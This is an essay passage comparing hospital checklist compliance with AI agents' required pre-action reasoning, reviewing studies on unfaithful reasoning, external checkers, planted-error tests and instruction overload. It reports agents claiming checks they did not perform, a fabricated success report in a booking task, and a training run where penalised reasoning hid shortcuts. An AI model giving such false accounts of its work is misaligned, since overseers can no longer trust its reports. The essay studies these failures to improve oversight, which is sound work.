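A parent knows a child's name, allergies and last meal, and has good reason to object if the nurse gets one wrong. In *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged*, Anderson, Tsao and colleagues (2018) observed 484 checklists before non-emergency operations on children and counted how many of six items staff said aloud: identity, procedure, site mark, weight, allergies and fasting. The median was five with parents present and two without.

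Staff also seemed to confirm more items when parents were engaged, meaning that they looked attentive and understood the questions. Staff confirmed each item in 28% to 78% of cases when parents were engaged, and in 1% to 9% when they were not. But this comparison is partly circular, because parents can hardly engage with a checklist that nobody is reading, and a nurse who runs the check well will also tend to draw them in.

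The comparison between parents present and absent is better, although the researchers did not randomize which parents attended. The result also makes sense, since a nurse can't easily recite an allergy list from habit in front of someone who knows the right answer. An adult patient who is awake at the sign-in could provide the same check, but nobody can once the patient is asleep and the family has left.

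Involving patients and families may also frighten them. Tan and colleagues surveyed 846 Chinese staff, and about half said they had seen a patient become anxious during repeated identity checks or talk of airway problems and blood loss. Hospitals could avoid some of this anxiety by asking patients only about what they know and discussing surgical risks elsewhere.

### Inspectors and fines

At one of the five Chinese hospitals, inspectors could walk in at any time to see whether a team was using the checklist. Staff who did not take part risked a fine of about US$15 and a mention in their annual appraisal. Observers watched 200 operations there and found that teams did 21 of the 22 WHO items every time. They did the remaining item, introductions, in only 6% of operations, and it is not on the Chinese health ministry's list. Average compliance was 96%, compared with 66% to 79% at the other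 four hospitals.

The paper records could not have shown this difference, because staff at all five hospitals had signed every checklist as complete. The penalty also applied to what an inspector saw in the room, so ticking the box did not prevent it. At the Canadian hospital, by contrast, staff could usually avoid trouble by ticking a box falsely rather than leaving it blank.

The hospital had started its inspections to gain points in a national ranking, so it may have been unusually ambitious in other ways. Tan and colleagues have no figures from before the inspections began. Staff accustomed to surprise visits may also have treated the study's observer as another inspector.

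Its figures for missing instruments raise a further doubt. Missing instruments delayed 48 of the 200 operations (24%), compared with 1% to 6% at the other hospitals. Tan and colleagues think the checklist helped staff notice and fix these problems before surgery began, but their table describes the delays as happening *during* operations. If the table is right, teams confirmed the equipment at every time-out and still started many operations without some of it. Inspectors who see a team discuss the equipment cannot easily tell whether anyone has looked in the tray.

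### Better practice or better forms

Education campaigns often report the most impressive figures, but many measure only the record. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* (Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 1,400 paper checklists at a hospital in Split, Croatia. The hospital's director first sent a letter insisting on the checklist. Quality staff then met with department heads and head nurses, and later reviewed the forms with department heads during an audit. The average share of the form that staff had filled in rose from 78% to 95%.

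Completion of the section listing the surgical team's names and signatures went from 71% to 100% right after the letter. The sign-out section rose only from 70% to 75%, then reached 88% by the end. Krstulović and colleagues note that one person, usually the circulating nurse, can fill in the staff section alone. A director's letter can get a nurse to complete a form, but it may do less to keep a surgeon in the room for sign-out. Nobody watched the operations, so the conclusion that surgical teams changed their behaviour goes beyond the evidence.

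The audit *Improving Compliance With the Surgical Safety Checklist* (Yousif, Alhadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 sets of operation notes from before and 50 from after a hospital in Sudan introduced training, feedback and a new template.

| Item in the notes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's address | 0% | 100% |
| Patient's gender | 0% | 100% |
| Equipment problems, before the incision | 8% | 100% |
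| Working pulse oximeter | 18% | 100% |
| Introductions | 22% | 100% |
| Mark on the surgical site | 54% | 62% |

The old notes left out patients' addresses and the new template had a field for them, so that improvement was presumably only in recording. The jump for the oximeter could have the same explanation, since staff may have been using one all along without writing it down. They may also have started using it, or started ticking the box without using it, and the notes don't show which happened. The small change in site marking is more believable than the perfect scores, because it suggests that staff did not simply tick everything.

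Another Sudanese audit, *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, took its baseline from old notes and then followed new operations as they happened, so some of the difference between measurements may come from the change in method.

More complete records can help whoever treats the patient next, but they can also leave management less informed. When a third of the sign-out boxes on a form are blank, managers may be able to tell where to look for trouble. They lose that clue if a campaign gets the boxes filled in without changing the sign-out itself. Direct observation can be simple. For *Ensuring Safe Surgery*, an audit in Karachi, trained auditors watched 60 operations before an education campaign and 60 after it.

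### Evidence from someone other than the person ticking

In New York, Adelaide, Auckland and Gloucestershire, the evidence of improvement came from someone other than the person filling in the form. That makes the results more credible, but it doesn't prove that outside observation caused the improvement, because only projects with observers can report better observed practice. In Auckland, the observer gave teams no feedback, so the improvement probably came from the posters and the new leaders.

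These projects also changed when the check took place, who led it or what happened when it failed. They acted early enough to help the patient being operated on. A New York team could repeat a failed time-out within minutes, whereas a Canadian nurse might get an error alert three weeks later. The projects also required more from surgeons and anaesthetists, as well as from the nurse completing the form.

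Voice recognition could provide another source of evidence. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust in England is piloting Voice-Care, which lets surgical teams complete the checklist by speaking, and is the first NHS trust to use it in surgery, according to National Health Executive's *Trust pioneers voice recognition technology to enhance surgical patient safety* (August 2026). The trust says the system ensures "100% compliance" with WHO standards, but has given no results to support this.

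A voice system could make it harder to tick a whole form before the operation, if staff can't dictate all the answers in advance. But it would not show that anyone else was listening or had looked at the wristband. The Swiss figures suggest this is a serious limitation, because staff there said far more items aloud than they checked.

Published tests of a similar Swiss prototype mostly measure whether the software works. Twelve surgical staff tried it alongside their normal work and rated it fairly easy to use (Medroa, Heining and colleagues, 2025, *Development and evaluation of a novel voice-enabled prototype to support consistent application*). In separate tests, it correctly interpreted 93% to 95% of commands. If a 19-item checklist took one command per item and errors were independent, the system would misinterpret at least one command in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of operations.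 Staff who have to keep correcting the system may soon start saying whatever it accepts.

### Surveillance, fading and trust

The New York hospital's camera system cost about $4,000 per camera, $7,500 per room for set-up and training, and $40 per room per day. With one camera in each of 23 rooms, that comes to about $264,500 at the start and $920 a day. The hospital kept the system partly because it also saved time. Gaps between scheduled operations were 14% shorter in the feedback rooms.

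To win staff over, it also blurred the video, deleted it after each audit, left out the sound and scored teams instead of individuals. The researchers believe this helped both union and non-union staff accept the cameras. But without sound, auditors could not tell which items a team had covered, and getting better evidence about the check generally means observing staff more intrusively.

Fines could also damage trust, because a nurse who expects a colleague to lose pay may be less willing to report that a check went wrong. Hospitals depend on such reports to learn about errors. The Chinese study does not show whether fines reduced reporting.

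The effects of observation may also last only as long as the observation does. In a hospital project described in *Evolution of the digital operating room*, video auditing raised hand hygiene compliance from 10% to 81.6%, and the improvement lasted throughout 75 weeks of feedback. The project doesn't show what happens when feedback stops, and neither does the New York trial, which ended with feedback running in every room.

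The benefits of training may fade as well. At the Tunisian hospital with no formal checklist policy, fewer records contained a checklist after a project team stopped training and reminding staff. Krstulović and colleagues are unsure how much of the improvement in Split would last without continued monitoring. A remedy built into the routine, such as having the surgeon lead the time-out, may last longer because nobody has to keep supplying it, but the Auckland study was too short to test this.

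Hospitals may need to observe only a small share of operations to deter false entries. In the earlier example of a nurse's incentives, a false "yes" was the easier choice because it was rarely discovered. If observers attended a random one in 50 operations and caught every false entry in those, the expected trouble from a false "yes" would rise from 0.2 units to about 4, compared with one unit for an honest "not done". Honesty would still be the easier choice if the hospital cut the penalty by two-thirds. At 10,000 operations a year, this would take about four observations a week. Making an honest "not done" less troublesome would also help, and would require no observers.

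In September 2026, HSSIB opened an investigation into how NHS organisations in England gain assurance that surgery is safe and what they do with the information. *Improving surgical safety through reporting, monitoring and learning* (Mitchell, 2026) outlines the investigation, which will also look at how the NHS and private hospitals share what they know. The investigation has no findings yet, and the announcement does not mention checklists, but hospitals that rely on completed forms for assurance will have to explain how they know that the checks took place.

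## Whether an AI agent's required reasoning checks anything

A company that makes its AI agent write out its reasoning before every risky action will soon have a large file of reassuring paragraphs. Like a hospital with a cabinet of completed checklists, it still has to find out whether the checks took place. The hospital findings give a reason for doubt:

1. Where people reward the record of a check and seldom test the check itself, the records become more complete than the checking.
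2. Training or deployment can reward an agent for writing pre-action reasoning without testing whether it verified anything.
3. An agent's pre-action reasoning can therefore become hollow.

The Canadian nurses are the clearest example of staff recording more checks than they carried out, though one hospital can't establish a general law. The claim about agents is easier to defend because it is only about what can happen. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the scorer gives points for a paragraph on risks, the model will learn to write one. It will learn to check the risks only if paragraphs written without checking lose points. Deployment can create the same gap between records and checks, for example if a program blocks a deletion until a field headed "verified" contains some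 text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backup is missing in 2% of training tasks and that an agent loses one point for deleting a database that has no backup. The scorer rewards speed, so it deducts 0.03 points for the extra step of looking for the backup. An agent that writes "I have confirmed that a backup exists" without looking loses 0.02 points per task on average, so training favours it over an agent that looks. If the scorer also checked the command log and deducted 0.05 points for each unsupported claim, the agent that looks would score higher.

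An agent can do all of this without being bored or afraid of a manager. It is also in a better position than a Canadian nurse who had to vouch for a check that a surgeon led. The agent usually controls both the check and the record, so it has no equivalent of a surgeon who has already left the room.

If the argument is right, three things should follow:

1. A completion rate near 100% is weak evidence of checking, because the paragraph costs almost nothing to write whether or not the agent has checked.
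2. Checks that need a fresh look at the files, screen or database fail before checks that the agent can answer from text it already has, because a fresh look takes an extra step.
3. Penalising an agent for what its reasoning admits hides the fault, much as error alerts for blank boxes taught nurses to tick them.

### Whether written reasoning changes the action

The main objection is that a model's written reasoning can change what the model does, unlike a nurse's tick, which can't change the operation. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning can therefore be part of the computation that picks the action, so a required paragraph could prevent an error even if nobody reads it.

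Studies from 2023 found that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this on agents. They built a small file system in which an agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. Occasional messages told the agent that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the history, which stayed in view.

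When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave its commands without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was about 2%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The researchers then took 400 saved decision points for each model and varied the text that came just before the command.

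| Text before the command | Attempts on a locked file, Qwen3-8B | Attempts on a locked file, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Dots, as long as the model's reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning written for a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| Accurate table of every file's lock | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not its length. The objection is correct for this task. A careful paragraph in the nurse's chart notes would not make the surgeon any less likely to cut on the wrong side.

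But reasoning can influence an action without checking anything. Mouseli and Moayedi also made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. In 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version, but it moved the file in 43 of them when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, even though the history showed that the file was locked. An agent that writes "this is the test database" without looking may therefore delete the real one because of what it wrote. This is also false assurance, but the agent is relying on a box it ticked itself rather than one a colleague ticked.

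The timing of the choice also matters, since reasoning that comes after the choice can only describe it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the open model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a direction. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. So the first half seems to have contributed to the decision, while the second half mostly came after it. Reasoning transplanted from other decisions redirected the move here too.

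For simpler choices, the decision may come earlier still. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small models chose between using a tool and answering without one. A simple classifier could predict the choice from the model's internal activity before the model wrote any reasoning. The classifier scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then altered that activity to push the model towards the opposite choice. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push.

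The reasoning often supported the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. The altered model's reasoning concluded that it should set the volume to 100. A reviewer who read only that reasoning would find a weak argument but no sign that the decision came from something else. But the early prediction did not always match the final choice, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

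A model may also judge correctly that an action should be blocked and still prefer it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open models the same scenarios in two forms. In one they asked whether to allow or block an action, and in the other they asked which action to take next. In the 60 test cases, the action would have worked but broken a stated policy. Qwen3-32B judged correctly that the action should be blocked but still rated it above the alternatives in 16 cases. Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

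In that comparison, however, the model did not have its own verdict in its context when it chose. When Chen and colleagues put a "block" verdict into the prompt, all three models' ratings of the actions changed substantially. This favours required reasoning, which would put the verdict where the model can use it.

These studies used small or mid-sized open models on narrow tasks, and today's strongest models may behave differently. Together, they suggest that written reasoning matters most when the model has to work something out in several steps. The locked files required that, while deciding whether a volume control can play a song probably didn't. The wording of a required check could therefore matter. A model asked "What could go wrong?" can respond by justifying a choice it may already have made. If it is asked "Which files will this command delete, given the changes since the last listing?",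 it has to work out an answer, which will be only as accurate as the listing.

### What agents report and what they have checked

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far an agent's conclusions go beyond what it has checked. Its agents reviewed public records to decide, for example, whether a report of a software flaw was ready for investigation. Each conclusion required certain checks, often with an alternative. A report might need a description plus either a severity rating and a reviewed advisory, or a link to a published advisory. If the reviewed advisory was missing, the agent could still look for the link.

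The main experiment used 480 tasks and Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model well behind today's best. Khosravi and Huo gave the agent more and more help, then added PRIME, a separate program that records the results of checks and blocks any conclusion those results do not justify.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Answerable tasks answered | Score for justified conclusions (out of 100) |
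|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 13.0% | 59.0% | 17.9 |
| Told to verify | 19.9% | 49.6% | 10.0 |
| Shown the requirements and its own ledger | 26.7% | 99.0% | 38.0 |
| Separate program blocks unjustified conclusions | 0% | 99.0% | 30.1 |
| Program also suggests the next check | 0% | 100% | 45.5 |
| Program also runs checks the agent left undone | 0% | 100% | 59.2 |

The agent that could see everything answered 99% of the tasks that had a justified answer, but it drew an unjustified conclusion in more than a quarter of all tasks. Answering more often explains part of the increase in unjustified conclusions from 13.0%, but it can't explain the effect of the instruction to verify, which produced fewer answers on answerable tasks and more unjustified conclusions.

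This supports the prediction that completion is weak evidence, though Khosravi and Huo counted conclusions, not paragraphs of reasoning written before an action. With the same information, two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, drew unjustified conclusions in 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks. The small Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 0.4%, but mainly because it hardly ever reached a conclusion.

Some examples support the prediction about fresh looks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a travel booking without capturing the page that would have shown the result. It still wrote "Perfect! I can see the reservation details page", created two real calendar events with flight times and a "confirmed" status, and gave a final answer that made the task look successful.

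*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in a simulated company. An agent had to tell several colleagues that their passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still showed the chat with Mike. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

In that case, the agent already had the evidence and did not use it. The same is true of many of PRIME's unjustified conclusions. In 67 cases, the ledger shown to the agent already recorded a failed check on every route to the conclusion it reported. Having the answer available doesn't guarantee a sound check, so the prediction can only be about which checks fail more often.

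An agent's old notes can also mislead it. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 points at which Qwen3-8B had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then told it that the lock had been switched. Without new reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when it could see its earlier notes and in ten when it could not. New reasoning only reduced the 31 to 21. Qwen3.5-9B was more careful when it reasoned, and in 36 of its 75 cases it checked the file before acting, as a good nurse would.

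These examples show that agents sometimes assume what they should look up. They are not evidence that checks requiring a lookup fail before other checks do, because none of the studies tested an agent on matched errors of both types.

There is less evidence on penalties. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then reported fewer shortcuts, but may not have taken fewer. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is what we would expect from the hospital argument.

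### Self-checks and outside checks

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, tried this with three more recent models in a simulated bank. They restored conversations to a point just before an important action and let each model continue, with or without an added instruction to identify the authorised goal, the requirements and any missing evidence "before acting". Gemini 3.1 Pro violated the bank's rules most often, GLM-5.2 less often and Claude Fable 5 only occasionally, and the instruction left this pattern largely unchanged. The comparison used only four starting points, with three runs of each per model and condition, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

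A more elaborate approach makes the agent audit its own reasoning. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model draft several lines of reasoning in different styles, then search them for faults such as missing assumptions, circular arguments and contradictions. The model repaired only the faulty steps and repeated the audit until it found no more faults.

Yuan and colleagues report more faithful reasoning, meaning that the available evidence better supported each step. Answers also improved. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, LLaMA-3.1-8B got 43.7% exactly right with their method, compared with 38.3% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A debate among several copies of the model scored 43.1%. But these were question-answering tests, in which the evidence is text. An audit of the reasoning can show that a claim about a backup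 has no support, but somebody still has to check whether the backup exists.

*No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with a separate checker in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The checker examined every action that would change something outside the conversation, such as placing an order, and could approve it, send it back or stop it. The averages below are for six models in both settings.

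| Arrangement | Share of executed critical actions that were correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80% | 37% |
| Agent reviews its own work | 81% | 38% |
| Separate checker using the same model | 86% | 44% |
| Separate checker using a stronger model | 90% | 49% |

Self-review helped in some settings and hurt in others. In the shop, five of the six models completed fewer tasks with it. The separate checker that used a stronger model made critical actions more accurate for every model in both settings. Both designs with a separate checker also kept a list of the customer's goals and constraints, but Yang and colleagues found that the list alone barely changed accuracy. The advantage therefore seems to come from the checker, and partly from its use of a stronger model.

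Some checks don't need a model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines an agent's commands before they run. It checks whether the command is well formed, the tool exists and the tool accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

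Althoubi also studied edits to computer code. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and somebody has since added a line above them, the edit lands in the wrong place. When edits relied on line numbers, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of files without any error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never silently corrupted a file under a strict matching rule, because they failed when the text didn't match. The quotation forces a comparison with the current file, whereas the agent can write down a line number from memory.

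A program like this can't check whether the agent *should* run the command. A valid instruction to delete the wrong folder will pass. PRIME can catch more because somebody has specified what each conclusion requires, but it is also limited to what they specified. Its perfect score follows from the design, since the benchmark judged answers by the same rules the program used to block them.

When Khosravi and Huo let a model judge written evidence instead of looking up exact values, PRIME accepted wrong judgments, and the rate of unjustified conclusions reached 4.6%. Requiring a second judgment to agree reduced this rate to 0.8%. In another test, on clinical trial reporting, PRIME drew unsupported conclusions for 3.2% of registrations when it ran the remaining checks itself. An agent with the same information but no enforcement drew none, though its conclusions were weaker. Most of PRIME's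 errors came from a rule that left out legitimate deadline extensions.

Blocking bad actions also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a good one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding rests on a single study.

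An outside check can also be wrong. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-examined ten announcements of completed software fixes on their own platform and could not confirm four of them in the stated file. But they found the relevant code somewhere for all ten, and they could not explain why one of their own checks had failed. The announcements were unreliable about where the code was, which is a less serious fault than claiming a repair that nobody made.

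### A test with planted errors

The direct way to find out whether an agent would catch a mistake is to plant some, since neither completion rates nor persuasive written reasoning can show this. Hospitals can plant mistakes only in drills, but a developer can run an agent in a copy of a whole computer system and delete the copy afterwards.

Suppose a developer gives an agent 200 deletion tasks on such a copy and requires it to reason before each action. In 40 of the tasks, the target is wrong. In 20 of these, the mistake is visible in text the agent already has, such as a request to delete the test folder that gives the live folder's address. In the other 20, somebody has moved current customer files into the folder, and the agent has to open it to find out. The agent catches an error if it stops or corrects the target before deleting anything.

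| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the action | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Wrong targets caught | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Caught when the error was in text already at hand | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Caught when the agent had to open the folder | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Correct deletions wrongly stopped | 8 of 160 (5%) |

The agent completes the required reasoning every time but catches only 30% of the mistaken deletions. It carries out 180 deletions, 28 of which destroy the wrong thing, and each of those 28 has a paragraph explaining why it was safe to proceed. The difference between the two types of error matches the prediction about fresh looks.

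The developer needs the 160 correct tasks because an agent that refused every deletion would catch all 40 errors but be useless. The developer should also give the same tasks to an agent that doesn't have to write any reasoning. If that agent also catches 12 errors, the required reasoning adds nothing. If it catches four, the reasoning probably helps, although with only 40 planted errors that gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 30% catch rate is roughly 18% to 45%.

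The command log can help explain the misses. If the agent never opened the folder, its claim to have verified the contents was hollow. If it opened the folder only after writing the claim, it was pre-charting. If it looked first and still deleted the files, it used the evidence badly, and requiring it to look again won't help much.

One wrong target in five is far more than an agent should meet in ordinary work, and an agent that notices the pattern may become unusually careful. Rarer errors would be more realistic but require more runs. At one wrong target per 1,000 deletions, planting 40 errors would take about 40,000 tasks. Zhang and colleagues' freeze-frame method would reduce the work, because the tester saves the situation just before the risky decision and asks the agent only for its next action. The developer should also score the agent on whether it catches the error, because scoring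 how candid or cautious its paragraph sounds would reward the very writing the test is meant to examine.

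## What happens to AI agents as required checks multiply

When an agent fails a test with planted errors, its developer will probably add another check, as hospitals do. This takes only a new line in the agent's instructions.

"Fatigue" could mean habituation to a repeated check or overload from too many things at once. A model doesn't become habituated across separate tasks, because using it doesn't change it. An agent that starts its ten-thousandth run from the same text as its first is in the same condition. It has no memory of the thousands of uneventful runs before it unless a developer supplies one.

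Checklist overload might affect AI agents as well as hospital staff. Everything in a run shares one context, the text the model reads as it writes, and the instructions in it may interfere with one another. The dilution prediction is that an agent does each check less reliably as its context fills with more checks.

### Many instructions at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. The top two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were nearly perfect until the list reached at least 150 words, while weaker models declined almost from the start. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models tended to include more of the words near the top.

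Newer models have surpassed those results. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The new models scored 100% with a 500-word list, so Arize lengthened it. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000.

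*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, which covered the essay's length, its closing sentence, and words to use or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with ten rules, but in none with 80. With 80 rules, none of the other four models followed them all in more than 2% of essays.

Some of that decline comes from multiplying the probabilities of following each rule, as with the 20-item surgical checklist. The last column of the table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 would have written a perfect essay if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given ten rules.

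| Number of rules | Perfect essays, observed | Perfect essays, if reliability per rule had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

Multiplication therefore explains only part of the fall. The rest could be due to dilution or to the task itself, because a short essay is harder to write when dozens of rules restrict its words.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on writing tasks with one to 12 constraints, excluding combinations that were impossible to satisfy. Models met a given constraint about 71% of the time when it was the only one and 41% of the time when there were eight. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so clashes between particular pairs don't seem to be the main cause of the decline. The decline varied a lot by model. Each extra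 constraint cut the pass rate by about 8% in relative terms on average, but by only about 2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Vasileva also had models plan before they wrote, the closest of her tests to pre-action reasoning. Planning did not change how many constraints they could handle. Correcting their own drafts, or making five attempts, let them handle only one or two more.

These results are evidence of dilution in writing tasks, but safety checks may be easier to combine. An essay has to satisfy every constraint with the same words, whereas an agent can check the backup and then the folder.

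### Long tasks and late steps

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tests something closer to a repeated check. McMillan (2026) told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every function it wrote or changed with a short marker. He put the instruction in a file of standing guidance and varied the file's length. Across 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, he found no detectable effect of length. The agent complied for 60% of functions with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line file. This is evidence against the idea that added guidance dilutes each instruction, at least for ordinary guidance of that length.

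Compliance did fall within sessions. The odds that the agent added the marker were about 5.6% lower for each further function it wrote. At that rate, compliance of 80% on the first function would drop to about 64% on the fifteenth. But the pattern varied by task. When the agent built a dashboard, it marked 98% of the component functions among the first three functions it wrote, but only 14% of those among the sixteenth to twenty-third. When it built a login system, compliance did not decline steadily. McMillan noticed the trend while analysing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

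The agent kept missing a trivial instruction, which closely resembles checklist fatigue but could have causes other than boredom. The instruction gets further back as the session goes on, and the model may copy its own recent functions, including those without a marker.

How far back in a conversation an instruction appears does seem to matter. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 103 scenarios like this one: a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long unrelated conversation, the user asks for another tidy-up without repeating the rule. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed such tasks by breaking the rule.

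| | Rule repeated with the task | Rule only in the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A long history did no harm when the user repeated the rule. Shen and colleagues then built a system that repeats relevant old rules alongside the new task and checks actions before they run. They observed no violations by GPT-5.5 with this system.

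Sometimes the agent no longer has the rule in its context. Software often summarises a long context to make room, and *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that such summaries can leave out safety rules, after which agents do things they had refused to do. Exempting the rules from summarising brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Adding constraints can also worsen the drop in compliance over a long conversation. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test with 50-turn conversations in which compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several constraints at once, it fell by more than 38%.

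Models seem especially likely to miss requirements that come due at the end of a task, much as surgical teams miss the sign-out. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting instructions 2% to 21% less often while doing another task, and they most often missed instructions about the end of the answer. A prominent reminder brought compliance back to 90–100%, but it became unreliable when there were several instructions.

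Agents also tend to leave verification until late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that they devoted less of their output to it than to any other duty and did most of it in the last part of a task. Every successful run included some verification. That doesn't prove verification caused the success, because an agent that goes wrong early may never reach verification.

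Early mistakes also make other evidence on late steps harder to interpret. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third. But the models rarely recovered from a first error, so early mistakes could explain later failures without any loss of attention. The study also used models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are much less capable than today's.

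### One step at a time

If distance is the problem, software can give the agent each instruction when it is needed. Schabert and Peters (2026) tested this in *One Step at a Time*, using 15,475 trials of business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods. Four open models either had the whole procedure in their instructions or received one step at a time from a server, which released the next step only after the model reported finishing the previous one.

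Models given the whole procedure at once used at least half of the expected tools in 76% to 95% of trials. Models given one step at a time did so in 95% to 99%. The difference was clearest in a procedure for vetting business customers. With the whole procedure, the models reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers while bypassing the prescribed verification tools, and a reviewer who checked only the answers would have passed all of them. Giving the models one step at a time cut that share to between 0% and 8%.

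Rewriting the procedures with explicit requirements and decision thresholds raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 61% to 83%. Unexpectedly, the share of its correct answers that bypassed the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the model could now infer some answers without running the tools.

Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, and the three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers. They did worst on procedures with many branches, where it helps to see what comes later. It also didn't ensure that models did everything. When Schabert and Peters counted only trials in which a model used every expected tool, GLM 5 fell from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%.

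### What would refute the dilution prediction

None of these studies measures whether extra safety checks make an agent miss errors it would otherwise catch. A developer could test this by giving one group of agents five essential checks and another group the same five plus 75 others that are relevant and don't conflict with them. Both groups would face the same planted errors, all of which the essential checks should catch.

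If the agents with 80 checks caught the planted errors as often as the agents with five, the prediction would be wrong for that model and kind of task. The developer should decide beforehand how small a difference to treat as no difference. If there is really no difference, about 560 planted errors per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of five percentage points from a 90% catch rate. A smaller share of perfect runs among the agents with 80 checks would not support the prediction, because more checks give more chances for a mistake even if each check is done just as reliably.

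An agent might handle 80 checks well at the start of a long run and poorly two hours later. If so, repeating the essential checks at the right moment could help more than shortening the list.

### The cost of thinking longer

Even if extra checks don't dilute attention, they take time and money. In the word-list test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, o4-mini took 12 seconds with ten words and more than seven minutes with 250. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that coding agents followed standing guidance files well, but that the files raised costs by over 20% on average without generally improving task success. Developers therefore have a good reason to cut required text, but they could easily cut a useful check along with the useless ones.

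Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy rose as reasoning got longer and then fell. It also describes "analysis paralysis", in which agents keep elaborating a plan without carrying it out. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), related work has found that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable.

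Comparisons of long and short answers can mislead, because hard questions probably make models both write more and make more mistakes. But length can also cause failure directly. In Arize's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

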